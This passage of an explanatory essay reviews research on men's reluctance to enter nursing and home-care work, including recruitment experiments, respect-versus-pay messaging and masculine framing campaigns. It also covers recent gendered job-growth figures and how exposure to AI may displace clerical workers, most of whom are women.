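Both percentages were real, from the organization's own records. A separate group received a plain email with neither the photograph nor the statement.

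The man's photograph did not encourage more men to apply. Men who saw it were 1.7 percentage points less likely to apply than men who saw a photograph of a woman, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women were about 7.5 percent less likely to apply when they saw the man's photograph. *Bridging the gender gap* (Delfino 2024) reports that, in follow-up surveys, these women were more likely to think the employer preferred men.

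Men were more likely to apply when they read that a smaller share of earlier workers had excelled. About 52 percent applied after reading that 89 percent had excelled, and the rate was 7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 14 percent, among men who read that 66 percent had (p = 0.04). Delfino estimates that the employer would have had to raise wages by 11 percent to get a similar response from a man of average talent for the job.

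Delfino thinks men want to know whether their ability will count. If nearly everyone does well, a talented man can't expect to achieve much more than anyone else. But if a third of the workers fall short, he may think he could do more for the families than they did, or that the employer notices and rewards good work. Delfino showed the emails to other people and asked how well they would expect to do. Men who rated their own ability highly expected to do about as well as the rest when they saw the 89 percent figure. When they saw the 66 percent figure, they expected to do better than the rest, but they did not think the job would be easier to get.

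The quality of the applicants fits this account. About 16 percent of the men who applied after the 66 percent message received a job offer, compared with 10 percent after the 89 percent message. The men hired after the 66 percent message also scored higher in assessments over the next two years, although only 43 men took jobs across all the groups. The account explains less well why more men applied. In the surveys, the gap opened mainly because less able men lowered their expectations, which should have discouraged them without attracting anyone else.

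It is also unclear how much the 66 percent message attracted men and how much the 89 percent message put them off. Compared with the plain email, men's applications were 4.9 points higher with the 66 percent message and 2.1 points lower with the 89 percent message, but neither difference was statistically significant. Employers should probably avoid advertising a very high success rate.

These men also differed greatly from Miller's displaced workers. They had degrees, which the program required, and had already shown an interest in social work. Delfino points out that such men may be less concerned than most men about working among women, so a photograph might matter more to a man who had never considered the job. That seems possible, but a picture in an email is a much weaker influence than the conversation that changed Stach's mind, and nobody has tested that kind of conversation in the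 same way.

### Respect or a raise?

In the last experiment in her dissertation, Suh compared a message about respect with an offer of more money. She recruited 1,084 American men, whose average age was 39, and gave them the same career questionnaire as in her other studies. She then told most of them that they were a good fit for nursing. One group also read that Americans had increasingly come to see nursing as prestigious since the COVID-19 pandemic, and saw three short testimonials from male nurses about how much others respected them. One of these nurses had supposedly been a restaurant manager and a car salesman. Another group saw a 20 percent higher salary and read that job growth was "excellent" rather than "average". For comparison, she told a fourth group that they would make good mechanical technicians.

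| What the men were considering | Average interest, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Nursing | 3.06 |
| Nursing, with the message about respect | 3.58 |
| Nursing, with 20% higher pay and better prospects | 3.00 |
| Mechanical technician | 3.91 |

The message about respect closed about 60 percent of the gap between nursing and the mechanical job, while the better pay and prospects had no effect. This supports Suh's earlier evidence that men see feminine work as less respected. Unlike the campaigns that try to make nursing look manly, she didn't present the work as less feminine.

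But the experiment measured stated interest, not applications. The higher salary was imaginary, and its benefit may be harder to feel while filling out a survey than admiration for nurses. Even after the message, average interest was below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical man was still not very interested. The message also combined a claim about prestige with stories from male nurses, and it is unclear from the results which of the two worked.

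INFORMS's *Masculinity Over Money* (2025), a press release for the published version of the research, concludes that addressing psychological barriers "is more effective than financial incentives". That conclusion is too broad, because Suh tested only one raise, in an occupation that already pays well. Home health aides earn far less than factory workers, and a 20 percent raise might give them a wage that a household can live on. Delfino's comparison with an 11 percent raise also assumes that higher wages attract more male applicants.

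A message about respect also has to be believable. After the pandemic, a hospital could plausibly tell men that people admire nurses. An agency that pays its aides near the bottom of the wage scale would have more trouble convincing men that people admire aides, especially if Williams is right that working-class men judge a job's dignity partly by its pay.

### Making care work masculine

Betsey Stevenson, the Michigan economist, would rather change how people describe the work. In December 2016 she advised Trump to "make girly jobs appeal to manly men", and in 2017 she told Solman that it was easy to imagine a culture in which carrying people to the bath was men's work. She repeated her advice to Trump in an NPR report, WYSU's *Women are getting most of the new jobs* (2026). She suggested that employers could present many health care jobs as work for people strong enough to lift patients,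 and that preschools could advertise for male role models, since children like rough play and building things.

The history of nursing partly supports her view. The nursing historian Patricia D'Antonio, cited by Advisory Board, says that until the later 19th century hospitals and armies gave men the nursing work that seemed to need strength and bravery, such as caring for patients during epidemics. The US Army Nurse Corps then excluded men through both world wars. If people once thought of some nursing as men's work, they might do so again.

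Nursing organizations have already tried presenting the job as masculine. In 2002 the Oregon Center for Nursing ran a campaign with the slogan "Are you man enough to be a nurse?" Another campaign, from the American Assembly for Men in Nursing, showed a nurse who got an "adrenaline rush" from both nursing and mountain climbing. The psychologist Jennifer Bosson argues that men experience manhood as hard to earn and easy to lose, so they avoid anything that might put it in doubt. She therefore suggested presenting nursing as dangerous and physically grueling.

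*Economist and NPR items examine male resistance to nursing profession* (2018), by the advocacy group The Truth About Nursing, argues that selling nursing to "real men" as a job full of blood and violence reinforces the ideas about gender that keep men out. This pitch may also attract people who want excitement and will be bored or careless with the rest of the work. The group would rather present nursing as skilled work that suits anyone. Jake Creviston, a nurse practitioner whom Miller and Fremson interviewed, agreed. He thought recruiters who want "the right men" should tell them how rewarding it is to hold a dying person's hand.

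Stevenson expects some people to take offense, but she thinks men need to see that they can care for others "and stay masculine". Her critics are thinking about the next generation, while she is thinking about men who need work now and whose ideas about manhood may not change in time. Her suggestion about lifting is also accurate, because an aide does need strength, and a man who applies for that reason will find that the job matches the description. A hospital that recruits with pictures of mountain climbers is taking a bigger risk, because most of nursing is nothing like mountain climbing.

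There is little direct evidence on which side is right. Suh's experiments with labels suggest that men like the same job slightly more when it is called masculine, but she did not test that approach against her message about respect. The effect on women is a more practical worry. If women send in nine out of ten applications for a job, a 7.5 percent drop among women, like the one Delfino found with the man's photograph, would cancel out a two-thirds increase among men. Employers who are already short of aides would struggle with many losses like that. A campaign about strength may not have the same effect as a photograph, but an employer could easily test the campaign on a small scale before adopting it.

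Richard Reeves, who runs the American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank, wants to go beyond a change of image, with policies and programs to bring men into nursing, teaching and social work. He told NPR that similar efforts were behind the growing share of women in science, technology and engineering, which "didn't happen by itself" but took years of organized work. He argues that patients, pupils and clients would benefit too, because people in these occupations should resemble the people they serve.

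Frank Dobbin, a Harvard professor who studies corporate diversity programs, offers some support for the comparison. He told MIT Sloan that recruitment aimed at women has a huge effect on who applies and on how many women are in management five or ten years later. Such programs send recruiters to places where the missing group already is, which for men might be a closing factory or an army base. They could also include the personal contact that an email lacks. But Delfino notes that few such programs exist for men, and that lessons from women's programs may not carry over if men face different obstacles.

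Pay is the most obvious difference. A woman who became an engineer could usually expect to earn more than in a typical female-dominated job, so the programs were encouraging a move that already made financial sense. A machinist who becomes a home health aide takes a pay cut. Reeves avoids much of this problem by choosing occupations that pay better than aide work, but a laid-off worker would still need to support his family while he trained for them.

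## Does the argument hold in the age of AI?

Miller's 2017 argument has held up well on health care, which is still adding jobs. Women still hold most of those jobs, and men are entering the field only slowly. Her account of who loses work has held up less well, because computers had been eliminating women's office jobs for years before she wrote, and AI now threatens many of those that remain.

### Who is getting the new jobs

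The United States added 369,000 jobs between the start of Trump's second term and the spring of 2026, and 348,000 of them went to women, according to the NPR report carried by WYSU. Health care alone added 390,000 in twelve months, which made up for losses elsewhere. Manufacturing lost 82,000 jobs since Trump took office.

A Labor Department spokesperson called the imbalance a "misleading snapshot" and said that both sexes were benefiting from a strong economy. The objection has some merit because the figures are net changes, which leave out men who filled jobs that other men had left. Also, when total growth is close to zero, a small difference produces a huge ratio, and 348,000 jobs is less than half a percent of all the jobs women hold. The count also excludes farm work and self-employment.

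But the pattern has lasted too long to be a quirk of one period. In *Why Are Women Over 100% of Jobs Gained Under Trump's Second Term?*, Konczal (2026) calculated that men held 6,000 fewer jobs in August 2026 than in December 2024, while the total number of jobs rose by 759,000. Women had gained only 53 percent of new jobs in 2023 and 2024.

Figures for single months are much less reliable. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Who runs the labor market?* that women took 158,000 of the 162,000 jobs added in August, but the economist Heather Long told her that the monthly split was "noisy" and that teacher hiring explained much of the swing. Scripps News (2026) reported in *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month.

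Job growth could have tilted toward women because employers in every industry started hiring more women, or because the industries that already employed mostly women grew faster. Konczal separated the two effects. Across eleven broad sectors, faster growth in female-heavy ones accounted for 84 percent of women's gains. Across 102 narrower industries, it accounted for 103 percent, so the workforce within those industries became very slightly more male. The economist Justin Wolfers reached a similar result in Platypus Economics' *The Pink-Collar Economy Is Here*, finding that mainly female industries had added 828,000 jobs since January 2025 while mainly male ones had lost 218,000.

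So Miller was right about where the growth would be. The same calculation supports her claim that men were not moving into it, since a large movement of men would have raised their share of jobs in the growing industries more than slightly. Men did gain jobs in health care, though. Private education and health services added 1,029,000 jobs, and women hold 77 percent of the jobs in that sector. If the ratio stayed the same, men gained about 237,000 jobs there and lost as many elsewhere. Some of the jobs they gained will have been hospital jobs that are not pink-collar, such as surgeon and janitor.

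Other men are not working at all. *The percentage of jobs held by men has been falling* (Ma and Wong, 2026) describes the growing proportion of men opting out of work as a larger trend than men's falling share of jobs. In *Trump's macho MAGA economy is a bust*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 11 percent of men aged 25 to 54 are outside the labor force. He blames the idea that the available jobs are women's work, and points out that registered nurses earn a median of $93,600 while production workers average about $50,000. But for a man without time to train as a nurse, the relevant comparison is with an aide's pay.

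### How many men do care work now

Men's share of care occupations has grown since 2017, but by so little that changes in how statisticians classify these jobs could explain some of the increase.

| Occupation | Men's share earlier | Most recent share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | About 10% (2017) | 12–13% (2026) |
| Nursing, psychiatric and home health aides | 13% (2017) | No exact match |
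| All health care support jobs, full time | 16% (2021) | 17% (2025) |
| All health care workers | 22% (2020) | Just over 20% (2026) |

The 2017 figure for nurses comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the recent one from Lichtenberg. According to other sources, men were already 13 percent of nurses in 2018, so their share may not have increased.

For aides, the 2017 figure comes from Data USA's *Nursing, psychiatric, & home health aides*. The nearest current figures are for health care support, a broader group that also includes medical assistants and personal care aides. Comparing them with the 2017 figure would exaggerate the change, because men already made up 17 percent of full-time personal care aides in 2017, according to Third Way's *Occupational Crowding in the US Economy*.

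Following the broad group over time is safer. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's database, shows 527,000 men in these jobs in 2021 and 647,000 in 2025. A second FRED series shows that the number of women rose from 2.74 million to 3.13 million. Men filled almost a quarter of the additional jobs. Their share of the total rose by one percentage point in four years, and at that pace it would take well over a century to reach half.

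The figures for health care as a whole are even less encouraging. In January 2020, the Las Vegas Sun's *Women's gains in the nation's workforce conceal a problem* reported that women were 78 percent of health care workers. In 2026, NPR reported that they were nearly 80 percent.

### From the factory to the office

Miller's 2017 article concentrated on jobs that men were losing. The New York Fed's *Women Have Been Hit Hard by the Loss of Routine Jobs, Too* (2020) covers men and women aged 25 to 54 in the two largest kinds of routine work, production and administrative support. It reports that between 2000 and 2019 men lost about one million of these jobs and women lost 3.5 million. Most of the women's losses were in office work, but women also lost production jobs at a faster rate than men did.

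Like the Bureau's projections for bookkeepers, this weakens the claim that the shrinking jobs were mostly men's. It does not show the opposite, because the count leaves out construction, repair and transportation, where the share of men working also fell. But any account of displaced workers that focuses on men still has to explain what the women did.

Many more women went to work in health care, particularly as nurses and aides. Men moved more into business services and engineering. Both sexes moved into low-skilled service jobs, and by 2019 the share out of the labor force had risen by nearly 3 percentage points for men and about 2 for women. The economists compared the whole population in two years and did not follow individuals, so the new nurses may have been young women who would have become secretaries in an earlier generation. Even so, women as a group adjusted the way Miller hoped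 men would.

AI has since drawn much more attention to office work. In August 2023, as Stanford HAI noted, the Times ran an article headlined *In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk*. The economists it quoted included David Autor, whom Miller had interviewed about automation in 2016. According to MIT (2023), the article also raised the possibility that AI would create opportunities for workers with less formal education.

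"Reversal" is a fair word if AI is compared with technology over the whole of the 20th century. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a study that matched the text of patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. It found that 20th-century technology generally favored jobs that employed more women, including clerical ones, over trades such as manufacturing and transportation. The researchers' model predicts that AI will do the opposite over the next five to ten years. But cognitive tasks had been growing more exposed to technology since the middle of the 20th century, so for workers such as bookkeepers, AI continues a change that earlier software began. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the researchers, calls the shift "a 50-year trend in the making".

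### Exposure and job loss

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss. An employer whose clerks work twice as fast might lay off half of them or give them more to do. Seegmiller's team found that when a technology took over only a small share of an occupation's tasks, employment in that occupation tended to grow, because workers could concentrate on the rest.

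The best-known estimate of who would suffer most from AI combines exposure with a measure of how easily workers could find something else. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings report, scored 356 occupations that cover about 96 percent of the workforce. They took exposure ratings from earlier research on language models. They then gave each occupation a score for adaptive capacity, which has four parts:

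- how much money its workers have in savings and other assets they could quickly spend, after debts;
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are growing;
- whether they live in densely populated areas, where there are more employers;
- how many of them are 55 or older.

About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Most of them, 26.5 million, are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as software development, law and financial management. But 6.1 million are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86 percent of these workers are women. The 6.1 million include 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 965,000 receptionists and information clerks.

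The 86 percent reflects the jobs women hold and doesn't show that women adapt badly. Many occupations have low adaptive capacity, but the 6.1 million workers are only in those also exposed to AI, which are mostly clerical. Mark Muro, another of the report's authors, told CBS News that the result was "more about what women do in the economy rather than what they are" (*AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*). The scores are averages for each occupation, so a 28-year-old receptionist in Chicago gets the same score as a 60-year-old receptionist in a small town.

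*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), the paper behind the Brookings report, uses "exposure" to mean potential changes to tasks, "not inevitable displacement", so exposure alone doesn't show whether these women will lose their jobs. Payroll records are the best source of evidence about actual employment.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a joint project with the payroll company ADP's research arm, covers 4.6 million workers at 25,000 firms. Employment has grown at every level of AI exposure since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though most slowly in the most exposed occupations. Job losses are concentrated among workers aged 22 to 25. In July 2026, the researchers published separate figures for young women and young men.

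| Occupations | Period | Women aged 22–25 | Men aged 22–25 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | Yearly since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |
| Least exposed fifth | Yearly since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
| Most exposed fifth | Past year | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 points |
| Least exposed fifth | Past year | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 points |

Young women did worse than young men both in the occupations most exposed to AI and in those barely exposed to it. If AI were harming women more than men in the same kind of work, the gap should be much wider in the most exposed occupations. Since 2022 it has been only slightly wider there, and in the past year it was narrower. The researchers therefore attribute the AI-related difference mainly to which occupations women and men work in. In their sample, 43.8 percent of women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations,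 compared with 32.4 percent of men. Something else must explain why young women also did worse in the barely exposed occupations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, lists education, industry and working hours among the possibilities.

*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, complicates this conclusion. It compared men's and women's employment within the same occupations between 2017–19 and the period from January 2023 to June 2026, and rated each occupation's exposure to AI from 0 to 3.5. For each additional point of exposure, men's employment grew by 6.3 percent and women's by 0.2 percent, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026). So at least in these data, women's job growth fell behind men's as exposure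 rose, even within the same occupation.

The divide was largest among people with no more than a high school diploma. Adkins (2026) reported in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that men's employment in this group rose by 8.8 percent per point of exposure, while women's fell by 9.5 percent. Among people with bachelor's degrees, employment did not change significantly for either sex. Few men without degrees work in highly exposed jobs, so a modest rise in their number can produce a large percentage increase.

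The two analyses could be compatible because they cover different periods and groups of workers. Pew's comparison starts before the pandemic, so some of the change it measured probably predates ChatGPT. Pew also included workers of all ages and separated them by education, while the Stanford comparison covers the youngest workers at firms that have used ADP for five years. Neither analysis can establish that AI caused the changes. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers wrote that they did not regard "any single study" as definitive (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

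The evidence so far fits a slow loss of entry-level office jobs better than mass layoffs of secretaries. But the payroll records only cover what employers have done with the AI models of the past four years, and better models could still lead to mass layoffs.

### If secretaries lose their jobs

Suppose a 53-year-old secretary, rather than a 53-year-old welder like Tracy Dawson, loses her job to a machine and considers becoming a home health aide. AI is much less of a threat to that work. Pew gives home health aides an exposure score of 1.14, compared with 3.09 for accountants. Most of her friends would not find the choice odd, and the norm Cherlin described does not apply to her. In Suh's experiments, women's interest in a job changed little when its label changed from masculine to feminine.

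Pay would be a bigger obstacle for her than for him. In the Bureau's 2014 figures, a home health aide earned about a third less than a typical production worker, but 41 percent less than a bookkeeping clerk and 58 percent less than an executive secretary.

Nursing would solve the pay problem, but a clerical worker would have to train for it. The Brookings scores suggest that many clerical workers have little saved to live on in the meantime and few skills that employers in growing occupations want. Older workers also have a harder time finding new jobs. During the Great Recession, people who lost their jobs between 55 and 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterward than those aged 35 to 44, according to research that Manning and colleagues cite. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that women also have less time to retrain because they do more of the unpaid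 care at home.

Norms would matter more if a secretary without a degree looked outside care work. Construction has low AI exposure and pays better than aide work, but hardly any women do it. The Las Vegas Sun article notes that women have moved in large numbers into men's professional jobs, while working-class jobs remain much more segregated by gender. The secretary might therefore face Dawson's problem in reverse, held back by employers' attitudes as well as her own.

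She might also like being a secretary. McArdle's point about professional identity applies to office workers as much as to machinists, although Betsey Stevenson told NPR that men more often define themselves by one line of work. Manning and colleagues state that their Brookings scores do not measure the loss of meaning and identity that can follow losing a job.

For most displaced secretaries, then, low pay would be the main obstacle to becoming an aide, and lack of training would be the main obstacle to getting a better job. Miller's explanation about masculinity does not apply to them, but her concern that society undervalues care work does. Higher pay for aides would help both the secretary and the welder, but a campaign to make care work seem manly would not help the secretary and might put her off.

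The masculinity argument would still matter for men, but perhaps less for those whom AI displaces. About 850,000 of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are men, and nearly all of them already work in offices where most of the workers are women. A man who has been a receptionist for ten years has probably accepted doing a job that people associate with women.

Mass layoffs of office workers could also make it harder for men to enter care. Health care added 390,000 jobs in a year. At that rate, it would take more than fifteen years to add a job for each of the 6.1 million workers. Manning and colleagues warn that their scores work best when layoffs are isolated. If AI eliminated many related jobs at once, experienced women would compete with men new to care for the same openings, and employers would have less reason to recruit the men or raise wages.

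### Boys and the men who might teach them

Miller has since given a reason for wanting men in these jobs that does not depend on unemployment. In 2025 she wrote that boys encounter few men in their daily lives. The Washington Examiner's *Where did all the male role models go?* (2025), a critical opinion piece, cites her figures: men are 3 percent of preschool teachers, 6 percent of child care workers, 21 percent of guidance counselors and 43 percent of high school teachers. They are a majority only among coaches and scout leaders.

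Men made up 40 percent of elementary school teachers in 1980 and just over 20 percent by the time Miller wrote. The newer figure probably includes middle schools, because Lichtenberg puts men at 11 percent of elementary teachers. Miller called for "more of a focus on recruiting and training men to work with children", which is close to what Richard Reeves wants.

The Examiner accepted that boys lack role models but thought Miller had missed the main cause, the decline of marriage. Miller had cited evidence that Black boys do better in neighborhoods with more fathers, even when the fathers are not their own. The Examiner replied that hiring male teachers would not add fathers to those neighborhoods. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, since a finding about fathers does not establish that male teachers would have the same effect. It is a weaker criticism of the proposal, because a school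 district can recruit male teachers whatever happens to marriage rates, and boys without a father at home might have the most to gain from them.

This argument applies to different men from those in Miller's 2017 article. Teaching and counseling usually require a degree, so they are a more realistic choice for a 20-year-old student than for a laid-off welder. Few male students seem to be choosing them. Men were 23 percent of public school teachers in 2024–25, nearly the same share as in 2011–12.
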